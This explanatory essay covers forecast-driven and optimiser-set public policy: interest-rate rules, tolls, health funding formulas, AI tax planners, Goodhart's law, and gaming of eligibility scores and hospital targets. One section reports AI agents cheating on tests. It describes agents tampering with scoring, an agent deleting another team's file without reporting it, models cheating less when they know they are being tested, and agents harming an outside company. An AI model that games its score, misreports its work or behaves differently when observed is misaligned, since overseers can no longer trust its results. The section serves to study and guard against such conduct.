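Woodford (2007), in *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, favours leaving the final decision to a committee because special factors are likely to affect the right interest rate at each meeting. The best coefficients for an interest-rate rule also depend on which kinds of shock hit the economy and how long they last. He prefers that a bank set a target for its own forecast, because the committee can then use whatever information is relevant. The Bank of England, for instance, often described its aim as a projection of 2% inflation eight quarters ahead.

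Without a formula, the public needs another way to check that the bank is keeping to its target. Woodford sees this as the main reason for a bank to publish its projections and explain its decisions. This check is weaker than a formula, because projections include judgement and a committee could adjust them to justify the interest rate it already wanted. But a predictable formula is of little use if it no longer suits the economy.

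Woodford distinguishes decisions by how often a central bank should revisit them. It might keep its target for years, reconsider its interest rate every several weeks, and decide each day how much cash to supply to the money markets. The tolls on Interstate 405 follow a similar pattern. Legislators set the speed target, a commission sets the minimum and maximum toll, and the algorithm sets the toll within that range every five minutes.

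AI could recalculate the interest rate implied by the Taylor rule after every data release, or give the committee more frequent forecasts. The committee would still have to choose the rule's coefficients and decide how much to trust an estimate of the output gap.

### Budgets that follow projected need

Public budgets usually have to change more slowly than prices, because a hospital cannot hire and dismiss nurses every week. England's National Health Service uses a formula to share out much of its funding among local areas. In simplified form:

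area's share = (projected population × need per person) ÷ total for all areas

The measure of need accounts for factors such as age and health. Suppose the service has £1 billion for two areas, each with a projected population of 500,000, and need per person is 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The first area gets £600 million and the second gets £400 million.

The total is fixed, so an error in one area's forecast changes the other area's funding. If the projection for the first area is 10% too high, that area gets about £623 million. The second area loses about £23 million, even though its own population forecast was correct.

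The health service moves each area's funding gradually towards the formula amount, to avoid sudden cuts. Suppose the first area now gets £550 million, and the service closes a fifth of the gap each year. The area gets £10 million more in the first year, and after five years it is still about £16 million short of the £600 million it needs under the formula. Health funding has little immediate effect on how many people live in an area, so a higher gain would be less likely to cause swings than in the parking example. But it would force the other area to cut services faster, and to reverse some of those cuts if the projection proved wrong.

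### Texas in February 2021

A high price can reduce a shortage only if buyers can use less or sellers can supply more. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power plants and gas equipment while demand for heating rose sharply. The state's grid operator began cutting off customers on 15 February, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power.

Texas capped the wholesale price of electricity at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times its usual level. During the blackouts, the market price at first fell well below the cap, partly because customers without power no longer counted as demand. The state's utility commission decided that this price did not reflect the shortage and ordered the grid operator to raise it to the cap. The price stayed there until 19 February.

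Many power plants could not run at any price, because they had frozen or had no gas. Most households paid fixed rates, so the wholesale price gave them no immediate reason to use less, and those without power had no use to cut. In the parking formula, this would be like a one-dollar increase deterring almost nobody. When supply and demand respond so little, a higher price mainly moves money from buyers to sellers.

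Some households had contracts that charged them the wholesale price. When that price reached the cap, they paid $9 per kilowatt-hour, so a home that used 50 kilowatt-hours a day would owe $450 a day. Some people received bills for thousands of dollars, which they could have avoided only by turning off their heating in freezing weather.

The operator stopped ordering blackouts late on 17 February but left the price at the cap for more than a day longer. The market's independent monitor at first estimated that this delay cost $16 billion, but later estimated that much less money would change hands. Texas has since lowered the cap to $5,000. A high cap can be useful because the chance of very high prices gives companies a reason to build spare plants and protect them from the cold. But companies make those decisions months or years ahead, and four days at the cap could do little to speed them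 up.

### Choosing the settings

The speed of adjustment should depend on how quickly reliable data arrive and how quickly people can respond. A driver can change lanes within minutes but may need months to change a work schedule or move house. San Francisco's transport code allows at most one parking price change on a block every 28 days. A city that doesn't know how drivers will respond can start with a low gain, measure the effect of each change, and raise the gain if the price takes too long to settle. It should also monitor nearby prices, because two algorithms that each settle on their own may not settle when they affect each other.

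Limiting the size of each adjustment reduces the damage from bad data. If a faulty sensor reports a jam on an empty road, a toll that can rise by only 50 cents at a time will do little harm before someone notices. But the toll will also rise slowly when the jam is real. An agency needs a fallback for when the system stops working altogether. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 468-270-077* allows officials to temporarily set tolls on Interstate 405 by time of day and level of congestion, within the usual minimum and maximum.

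A maximum price protects users but can leave the system unable to meet its target. Cook and Li found that in 2019 the toll for the full southbound trip on Interstate 405 was at its $10 cap at 8 a.m. on most days. They estimated that a $12 cap would bring total benefits of $1,700 a day. In 2024 the state raised the cap to $15. The Daily Herald's *I-405 express lanes soon to become more expensive for commuters* reports that officials had received more than 5,000 emails about the proposed increase, 4,200 of them opposing it, although the maximum toll applied to only about 4% of trips.

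Even with the higher cap, traffic in the Interstate 405 express lanes averaged more than 45 miles an hour for only 83% of peak time in the first half of 2025, below the 90% target, according to the Washington State Transportation Commission's *2026 Annual Tolling Report* (2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, revenue from these lanes and those on State Route 167 rose 31%, while the number of trips rose only 3%. Officials have considered a cap of $18, but one told KIRO 7 that "the higher you go, the more difficult it is for people to afford" the lanes. Requiring more passengers for a free trip could reduce traffic without raising the maximum toll as far.

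Minimum prices can serve a different purpose from the rest of the system. In 2026, San Francisco voted to raise its minimum meter rate from 50 cents to $1 an hour to help reduce a projected budget deficit (ABC7 News, *SF approves parking meter rate hike*, 2026). On a block where the occupancy rule would set a price below $1, the new minimum raises revenue but leaves more spaces empty. A minimum can also affect far more streets than a maximum. After ten adjustments in the pilot, when the minimum was 25 cents, Millard-Ball and colleagues counted 179 blocks at the minimum and nine at the $6 maximum.

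Users need to know a price early enough to choose something else. Drivers on Interstate 405 see the current toll on two signs before they enter the express lanes. Ethereum users can set the highest fee they will pay, and their transactions wait if the base fee is above it. A similar limit on tolls would suit a delivery company that can send its vans at any time of day, but it would not help someone who has to start work at eight.

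Some people cannot pay the price even with plenty of notice. Critics call toll lanes "Lexus lanes" because wealthy drivers can buy a faster journey. But Cook and Li estimate that drivers in the poorest quarter of areas gain most from the tolls on Interstate 405. Poorer drivers tend to make longer trips there, and the algorithm charges less per minute saved on long trips. During the morning peak, the median price per minute saved was $0.48 on the full-length trip and $14.65 on one of the shortest trips. This result depends on how the state uses the money. Drivers as a group lose $29,100 a day before the $37,600 in toll revenue is counted, so the overall gain assumes that all of the revenue benefits the public.

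The commission has considered a 50% discount on two new expressways for households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level, and aimed to introduce it by December 2026. Cook and Li estimate that a discount of this size on Interstate 405 would reduce revenue and slow the express lanes, but accept that policymakers may still want it to help poorer drivers. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) compares discounts with travel credits. Drivers who can save unused credit still have a reason to avoid the busiest times, whereas a discount makes every trip cheaper, even at those times.

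A supplier of a necessity such as electricity could charge a fixed price for a basic amount and the market price only for use above it. In Texas, this would have protected a household heating one room, while giving a neighbour with a heated pool a strong reason to turn off its heater.

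## Choosing what an optimiser maximises

An optimiser can set a whole budget at once, whereas a parking formula moves one price towards one target. The optimiser needs an objective to score results, constraints on what it may choose, a model that predicts the result of each choice, and a way to search for the choice with the highest predicted score.

Suppose a city has $1 million to divide between legal aid for tenants, rent grants and a night shelter. It gives an optimiser the objective of preventing as many evictions as possible, and the only constraint is the size of the budget. The model comes from past years' results:

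evictions prevented = 20√*x* + 60√*y*

Here *x* is spending on legal aid and *y* is spending on rent grants, both in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since a programme needs four times the money to double its effect. A search finds that the best plan is $100,000 for legal aid and $900,000 for rent grants, which would prevent 200 evictions. Splitting the money equally would prevent only 179.

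The night shelter gets nothing, because it prevents no evictions. To fund it, the city would have to change the objective or add a constraint, since a better model or a faster search would still give it nothing.

### Learning taxes in a simulated economy

Researchers have tested optimisers on harder problems than this, mostly in simulations and games. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Workers differ in building skill, so some earn much more than others. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

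The planner and the workers are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system comes to favour actions that raise its score. A worker's score rises with its after-tax income and falls with the amount of work it does. The planner's score is a measure of social welfare. Because the workers keep learning too, the planner has to find taxes that still score well after the workers have adapted to them.

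The researchers first tried a simpler economy where each worker chooses only how much to work. The planner set nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which gives the best taxes in that case. In the full simulation with four workers, the planner outperformed the Saez formula by 8% on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer workers, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

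One reason is that the formula ignores how workers affect each other. When the most skilled builder in the simulation faced higher taxes, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold them lost income. The planner kept its lead even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

The choice of objective could reverse the ranking of two tax systems. The Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on the welfare measure that favoured poorer workers, but the federal taxes often won on equality multiplied by productivity. Multiplying the two is itself a judgement about how much output to give up for equality. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper on the system, reports that the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. Together, these changes raise the product by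 31%. If a government cared more about output and used equality × productivity⁴, the same changes would lower the score by 8%.

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy. The planner's tax schedules put the highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on either side. The researchers could not give an intuitive explanation for these schedules, so a finance minister would find them hard to defend in parliament.

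### Using votes as the objective

The AI company DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare measure by having its system maximise votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a four-player game with ten rounds. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

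The researchers collected records of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last round played for extra money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
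|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| An AI rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by people trained as referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

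The "rational" version had the same objective, but its virtual players maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. An optimiser with a reasonable objective can therefore fail if its model of how people respond is inaccurate.

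Votes are also an imperfect objective. A vote counts the same whether a player slightly prefers a rule or loses heavily under the alternative. The AI's rule won 54.5% of the vote overall, but support differed between groups. In the groups with the most unequal starting amounts, only 47.4% preferred it to its closest rival, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from an even split.

### Common pools and language-model planners

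The next DeepMind experiment used a resource that people could exhaust. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) designed a game in which a planner gives out units from a pool that holds up to 200. Four players each decide how much to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. The objective was to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, so a good planner had to keep the pool from running out.

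When the planner gave everyone equal shares, many players returned little, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave players shares in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing once received nothing from then on. A planner trained by reinforcement learning produced about 150% more for the players than the proportional rule, with much less inequality. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

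The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

*w* = (pool ÷ 200)²²

Players get equal shares when the pool is full, but at 180 units *w* is only about 0.1, so they receive mostly in proportion to what they returned. The simple rule matched the AI planner's total with less inequality. A retrained planner later achieved a higher total, but players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. A government could likewise use an optimiser to find a good policy, which officials then turn into a published formula. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a learned planner can sustain cooperation when people share resources only with their neighbours.

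*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to simulate both a tax planner and 100 workers, whose invented biographies were based on US census data. The planner used summaries of incomes and past welfare scores to propose changes to seven tax brackets. Its taxes scored 93% higher on welfare than the US federal schedule. A conventional search that started from the planner's taxes raised the gain to 114%.

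The size of these gains may depend heavily on how the researchers measured welfare. The language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and a mismatch in one bracket could halve a worker's welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another language-model planner outperformed three other tax systems, including the Saez formula, but this was also in a simulation. The DeepMind games are better evidence about human behaviour because people played for real money. Still, a game for four players is very different from a national tax system, and a government would need field trials before relying on any of these planners.

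### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, described the problem now named after him. British officials had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, interest rates and incomes, and hoped to use it to guide monetary policy, but it broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, quotes the remark to explain why optimisation magnifies small errors in an objective.

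David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later identified four ways in which this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each can affect public spending:

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, so the highest scores are partly luck. | A ministry expands the job scheme with the best trial result, and the scheme does only half as well afterwards. |
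| Extremal | The proxy tracks the outcome in the usual range but not beyond it. | Hospitals with average stays of five days do better than those with eight. An optimiser cuts stays to one day and sends home people who are still ill. |
| Causal | The proxy and the outcome move together, but changing one does not change the other. | Districts with more library cards have better readers. A city pays for more cards, and reading does not improve. |
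| Adversarial | People alter their behaviour to score well. | A job centre that earns a fee for each placement concentrates on people who would have found work anyway. |

Officials also make these mistakes without AI. An optimiser's search makes extremal errors more likely because it can consider plans far outside the data. *Embedded Agency* says that such failures often come with little or no warning, since the proxy may have worked well until then.

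### Picking the best of many programmes

The effect of the regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose an optimiser scores 100 programmes and funds the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the programme's true value and a measurement error, which are independent and each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5, but the winning programme's true value averages only about 1.8. A high score is equally likely to come from high value or from a lucky error, so on average half of it is error. In general,

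expected true value = score × *V*/(*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true values and *E* is the variance of the errors. An agency that knows both can correct its expectations before it announces a result. The search is still worthwhile, because a programme chosen at random would have an average value of 0.

The outcome is much worse if a few errors are enormous, as when a clerk enters a cost in thousands of dollars into a field meant for dollars. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar central peak but produces extreme values far more often.

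| Programmes | Errors | Typical top score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | Normal | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | Cauchy | 46 | Below 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Cauchy | 4,600 | Almost 0 |

With normal errors, searching more programmes leads to a better choice, even though the chosen programme does worse than predicted. But if the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a wider search makes the choice worse, because the winner is almost always the programme with the largest error and its true value is close to the average of all programmes.

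El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how common these extreme errors are. In some cases pushing the measure further is merely useless, while in others it harms the true goal. Before letting an optimiser compare thousands of options, an agency should therefore examine its largest past errors, which matter more here than the average one.

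### What the objective leaves out

A city could measure evictions perfectly and still close its shelter if its objective omits shelter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of omission mathematically. In its model, people value several things that compete for limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. The optimiser gains by taking resources from whatever the objective omits. The paper identifies the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely will make people's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

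That conclusion requires the strong assumptions that people always want more of each thing and that the harm from losing the omitted one has no limit. If every halving of the shelter's budget did as much harm as ten evictions, the total harm would grow without limit as the budget approached zero. In reality, the most harm the optimiser could do to the shelter is to close it, which would be serious but finite. The model is more realistic when the omitted item is something like clean water or public trust, where losses can keep spreading.

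Adding items to the objective can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead an optimiser to abandon the goal. Suppose an employment service earns one point when a client finds a job and 0.05 points for each month a client spends in training. If placing one client takes a caseworker 30 months, placements earn about 0.03 points a month. Keeping the client in training earns 0.05, so the optimiser would never place anyone. The service could avoid this by rewarding only jobs and letting the model predict how much training helps clients find them.

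### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A widely used algorithm in American healthcare had an objective that seemed reasonable but misdirected help. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the health records of almost 50,000 patients at a large hospital.

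The algorithm did not use patients' race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified people for extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

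The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer to make it predict a combination of cost and health instead. In data on about 3.7 million patients, this reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. The test used existing records, so it shows that the scores became fairer but not whether patients' health improved.

The original algorithm would have had the same bias even if it had forecast cost perfectly. An agency can look for this kind of fault before launch by checking whether people from different groups with the same score need the same amount of help.

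### AI agents that pursue the score

The optimiser in the eviction example can only divide money between programmes. A city might instead give an AI agent access to municipal computer systems and ask it to reduce evictions. The agent could then also raise its score by altering the records or reclassifying evictions as voluntary moves.

AI agents do sometimes cheat in this way. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat in ordinary tasks. Examples include tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a news report by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give these rates for December 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios:

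| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. As in the shelter problem, the agent achieved its stated objective by sacrificing something the objective did not mention.

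These estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models' low rates are encouraging, but at a rate of 0.8%, an agency that made 1,000 spending decisions a year would still expect about eight cases of cheating. The rate for budget decisions could be higher or lower than the rate for the tasks Gray Swan used.

Low cheating rates in tests may also be misleading if models behave better when they know someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying it was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the task was designed to tempt the model.

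The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its cybersecurity test runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, over 475 runs each. Asking the agents about it afterwards was an unreliable check, because AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Such behaviour can also harm outsiders, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked another company while trying to score well on a test.

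An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the data and software used to calculate the score where the agent cannot change them. It could also have an independent office count the outcome, as a school uses outside examiners.

### Making a flawed objective safer

Combining several measures, like combining several forecasters, helps most when their errors are independent. If the agency choosing among 100 programmes averaged two equally accurate measures instead of using one, the true value of the programme it chose would rise from about 1.8 to 2.0. Measures of different things, such as evictions and health, can also show when a plan improves one at the expense of the other. But somebody has to choose their weights, and a plan that does very badly on one measure can still be chosen if it does well enough on the rest.

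A hard constraint prevents that trade. If the city required at least $200,000 for the night shelter, the best plan would put $80,000 into legal aid and $720,000 into rent grants, and prevent 179 evictions instead of 200. Councillors could then debate whether the shelter is worth 21 evictions. The optimiser will give the shelter exactly $200,000, so if that minimum is slightly too low, the shelter will be short of money every year. Constraints also can't protect against harms that nobody has thought of.

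A written prohibition is a weaker limit on an AI agent than a constraint in the software. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Telling them explicitly what they must not do, and that they would fail if they did it, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. A city should therefore enforce a spending limit through its payment system, which can reject a transfer over the limit whatever the agent decides.

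Another approach is to choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one, as Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2016. With 100 programmes and normal errors, choosing at random from the top ten would lower the average true value from 1.8 to about 1.2. With Cauchy errors, it would raise the value from below 0.1 to about 0.3, because most of the ten would not have enormous errors. The method therefore reduces the harm from extreme errors but gives worse results when the agency's data are good. If there is time, checking the top ten by hand would often be better, and easier to explain to the people whose programmes lose.

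An agency can also limit how far an optimiser may depart from the current budget, which keeps it closer to conditions that the data cover. Karten and colleagues let their planner change each tax rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time. But such a limit also protects spending that was already wasteful.

A more direct response to an incomplete objective is to treat it as uncertain. Suppose councillors believe the shelter has a 50% chance of being worth nothing to residents and a 50% chance of being worth as much as rent grants at the same level of spending. An optimiser that maximised the average over both possibilities would give the shelter $184,000. It could also calculate how much the plan would improve if the city asked residents first. But this works only if the shelter is on the list of possibilities. If noise is left off the list, the optimiser will not set money aside in case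 noise matters.

When nobody foresaw an omission, people have to revise the objective after seeing its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting people update an incomplete objective over time can lead to better outcomes. In a city, an elected council would be the natural body to do this, since weighing evictions against shelter beds is a value judgment. The council has to act before the damage is permanent, because a shelter that has sold its building cannot reopen as soon as the objective changes.

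Revising too often can also reduce welfare. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, the planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it could change taxes every eight steps, compared with 90% when it had to wait 128 steps. With short tax years, workers had no time to adapt, so the planner was reacting to temporary results. A council could review the objective once a year and keep an emergency power to suspend a plan between reviews.

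Regular votes do not protect everyone, either. When Karten and colleagues let three workers simulated by language models elect one of themselves to set taxes, two of them repeatedly put each other in charge and left the third about 25% worse off. Three voters are a very small electorate, but real majorities have also used their votes to leave minorities worse off. Some constraints, such as a minimum income or equal access to treatment, therefore belong in laws that a council cannot change at its annual review.

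## Preventing recipients and officials from gaming the rule

When funding depends on a measurement or forecast, some people will gain by changing it. Applicants can alter the behaviour that the rule measures, officials can alter the report or the forecast, and outsiders can feed the forecaster false information. These problems need different safeguards, since a scoring formula that applicants cannot fool does not stop a clerk from entering false answers.

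### When applicants can buy points

Children from homes with more books do better at school. But if a school chose pupils by counting their parents' books, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game in which a designer publishes a rule and applicants then change their data only if doing so costs less than the benefit they would get.

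Suppose a city offers a $200 training grant to anyone who scores at least 60 on an aptitude test. Coaching costs $20 a point and raises the score without improving aptitude. Applicants who would otherwise score 51 to 59 will pay for it. The city can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 69. Someone at 59 would then have to spend $200 on coaching to get the $200 grant, while someone at 60 would spend $180 and gain $20.

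The right people now get the grant, but honest applicants at 60 to 68 have to buy coaching they didn't need before, and any who take the test without it get nothing. If applicants in a remote district pay $40 a point, those at 60 to 64 will give up, while equally able people elsewhere still get the grant. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups with different costs like these. Such differences can make unfair treatment worse, according to *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018).

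### A field experiment in Kenya

To design a rule this way, an agency has to know how easily people can change each thing it measures. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this with 1,557 people in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets a loan. In the early weeks, the app offered random payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times more strongly to payment than the number of people they called during working hours did.

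The researchers then built rules to guess characteristics such as income from phone habits. A standard rule assumed that people would keep their usual habits. The alternative, a "strategy-robust" rule, assumed that they would respond to the reward:

habit under the rule = usual habit + reward per action ÷ cost of changing the habit

The robust rule therefore put less weight on habits that were easy to change. To predict income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents.

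In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

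Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. A published robust formula had an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard formula, so the agency could publish its rule with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, but it doesn't show that phone data should decide who gets benefits. The robust rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495). Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. Participants also had only about a week for each challenge, whereas benefit claimants would have years to find easier ways to game the rule.

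Many companies instead retrain a standard rule whenever people learn to beat it. In the simulations, about four rounds of retraining brought the standard rule close to the robust one, but further rounds made it worse. Dropping every habit that people could easily change from the rule also discarded some useful information.

### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, local officials seem to have done much of the manipulation. The government scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 using their answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

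In 1997 the central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, many more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which were not used to decide benefits, showed no such gap, so a recession or a change in the population is unlikely to have caused it.

In one municipality, the records showed interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Checking the arithmetic would have caught little of the cheating, because cheaters more often falsified the answers, and in most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers.

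Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The gap at a score of 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests politicians were exchanging eligibility for votes. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though this evidence is weaker. If the extra recipients were also in need, the harm would be smaller than the budget figure suggests.

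Households can manipulate a score without an official's help. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) find that scores in Georgia's national welfare programme also bunch at a cutoff, and study how households produce this pattern. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

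### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

From 2001, the English health service published star ratings based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how many local services met a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments further ahead, which did not help patients who wanted to see a doctor the following week. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* gives an example of gaming from eye services in Bristol, where hospital staff met the target for new outpatients partly by delaying follow-up appointments, and some patients lost vision as a result.

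Bevan and Hood also describe a "ratchet" effect, which matters for policies based on forecasts. If officials base next year's target on this year's results, a manager who does very well gets a harder target. Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan only slightly. A budget formula that forecasts need from past spending can discourage departments from saving money, since those that do will get less next year.

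Despite the gaming, the targets probably did more good than harm. According to the Institute for Government's *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, waits for planned treatment fell much faster in England than in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which managed performance differently. There is also good evidence that a four-hour limit in emergency departments substantially reduced deaths.

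A more recent dispute concerns patients who leave the waiting list without a recorded reason. The government wanted 65% of patients on the list to have waited less than 18 weeks by March 2026. Suppose 620 of 1,000 patients (62%) meet that standard. Removing 50 people who have waited longer raises the figure to 65.3% without treating anyone. Some removals are proper, because patients die, recover or pay for private treatment. But according to LBC, hospitals received £33 for each patient they removed through checks of the list, so they had a reason to remove people whether or not those people still needed care.

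England met its elective target, but experts told HSJ, in *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, that a record number of unreported removals from the waiting list had produced most of March's improvement. NHS England's head of statistics replied, in Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, that such removals had made up about 15% of departures from the list for decades and were lower than before the pandemic.

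The published figures cannot show whether hospitals gamed the target. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) explains that the number of unreported removals is the opening list plus new arrivals, minus completed treatments and the closing list, so it also includes reporting errors. *Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026), a document on the Office for Statistics Regulation's website, puts the payments for checking lists at £32.5 million in 2025–26. It adds that nobody has published why each patient left or what happened to them afterwards.

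### A deficit forecast that triggered spending cuts

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 tied US federal spending to a forecast. Its limit on the budget deficit fell from about $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. A forecast deficit too far above the coming year's limit triggered automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security and many others were exempt.

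Two offices made the forecasts, one working for the president and one for Congress. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, then used them to specify the cuts that the president had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, and the court held that such an officer could not exercise executive power.

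In 1987 Congress gave the decisive forecast to the president's budget office and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. This solved the constitutional problem, but the office answered to a president who wanted to avoid the cuts. Its projections tended to assume strong growth and low interest rates. The deficit limit for 1990 was $100 billion, and the official forecast was close enough to it that only modest cuts followed. The actual deficit was about $221 billion. The optimistic projections explain only part of the gap, because the economy also weakened and the government had to rescue failed savings banks.

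The law tested the forecast around the start of each financial year and did not require anyone to make up for a later overrun, so costs that appeared after the test did not count. Congress also moved a military payday from one financial year into another, which improved one year's figures without saving any money.

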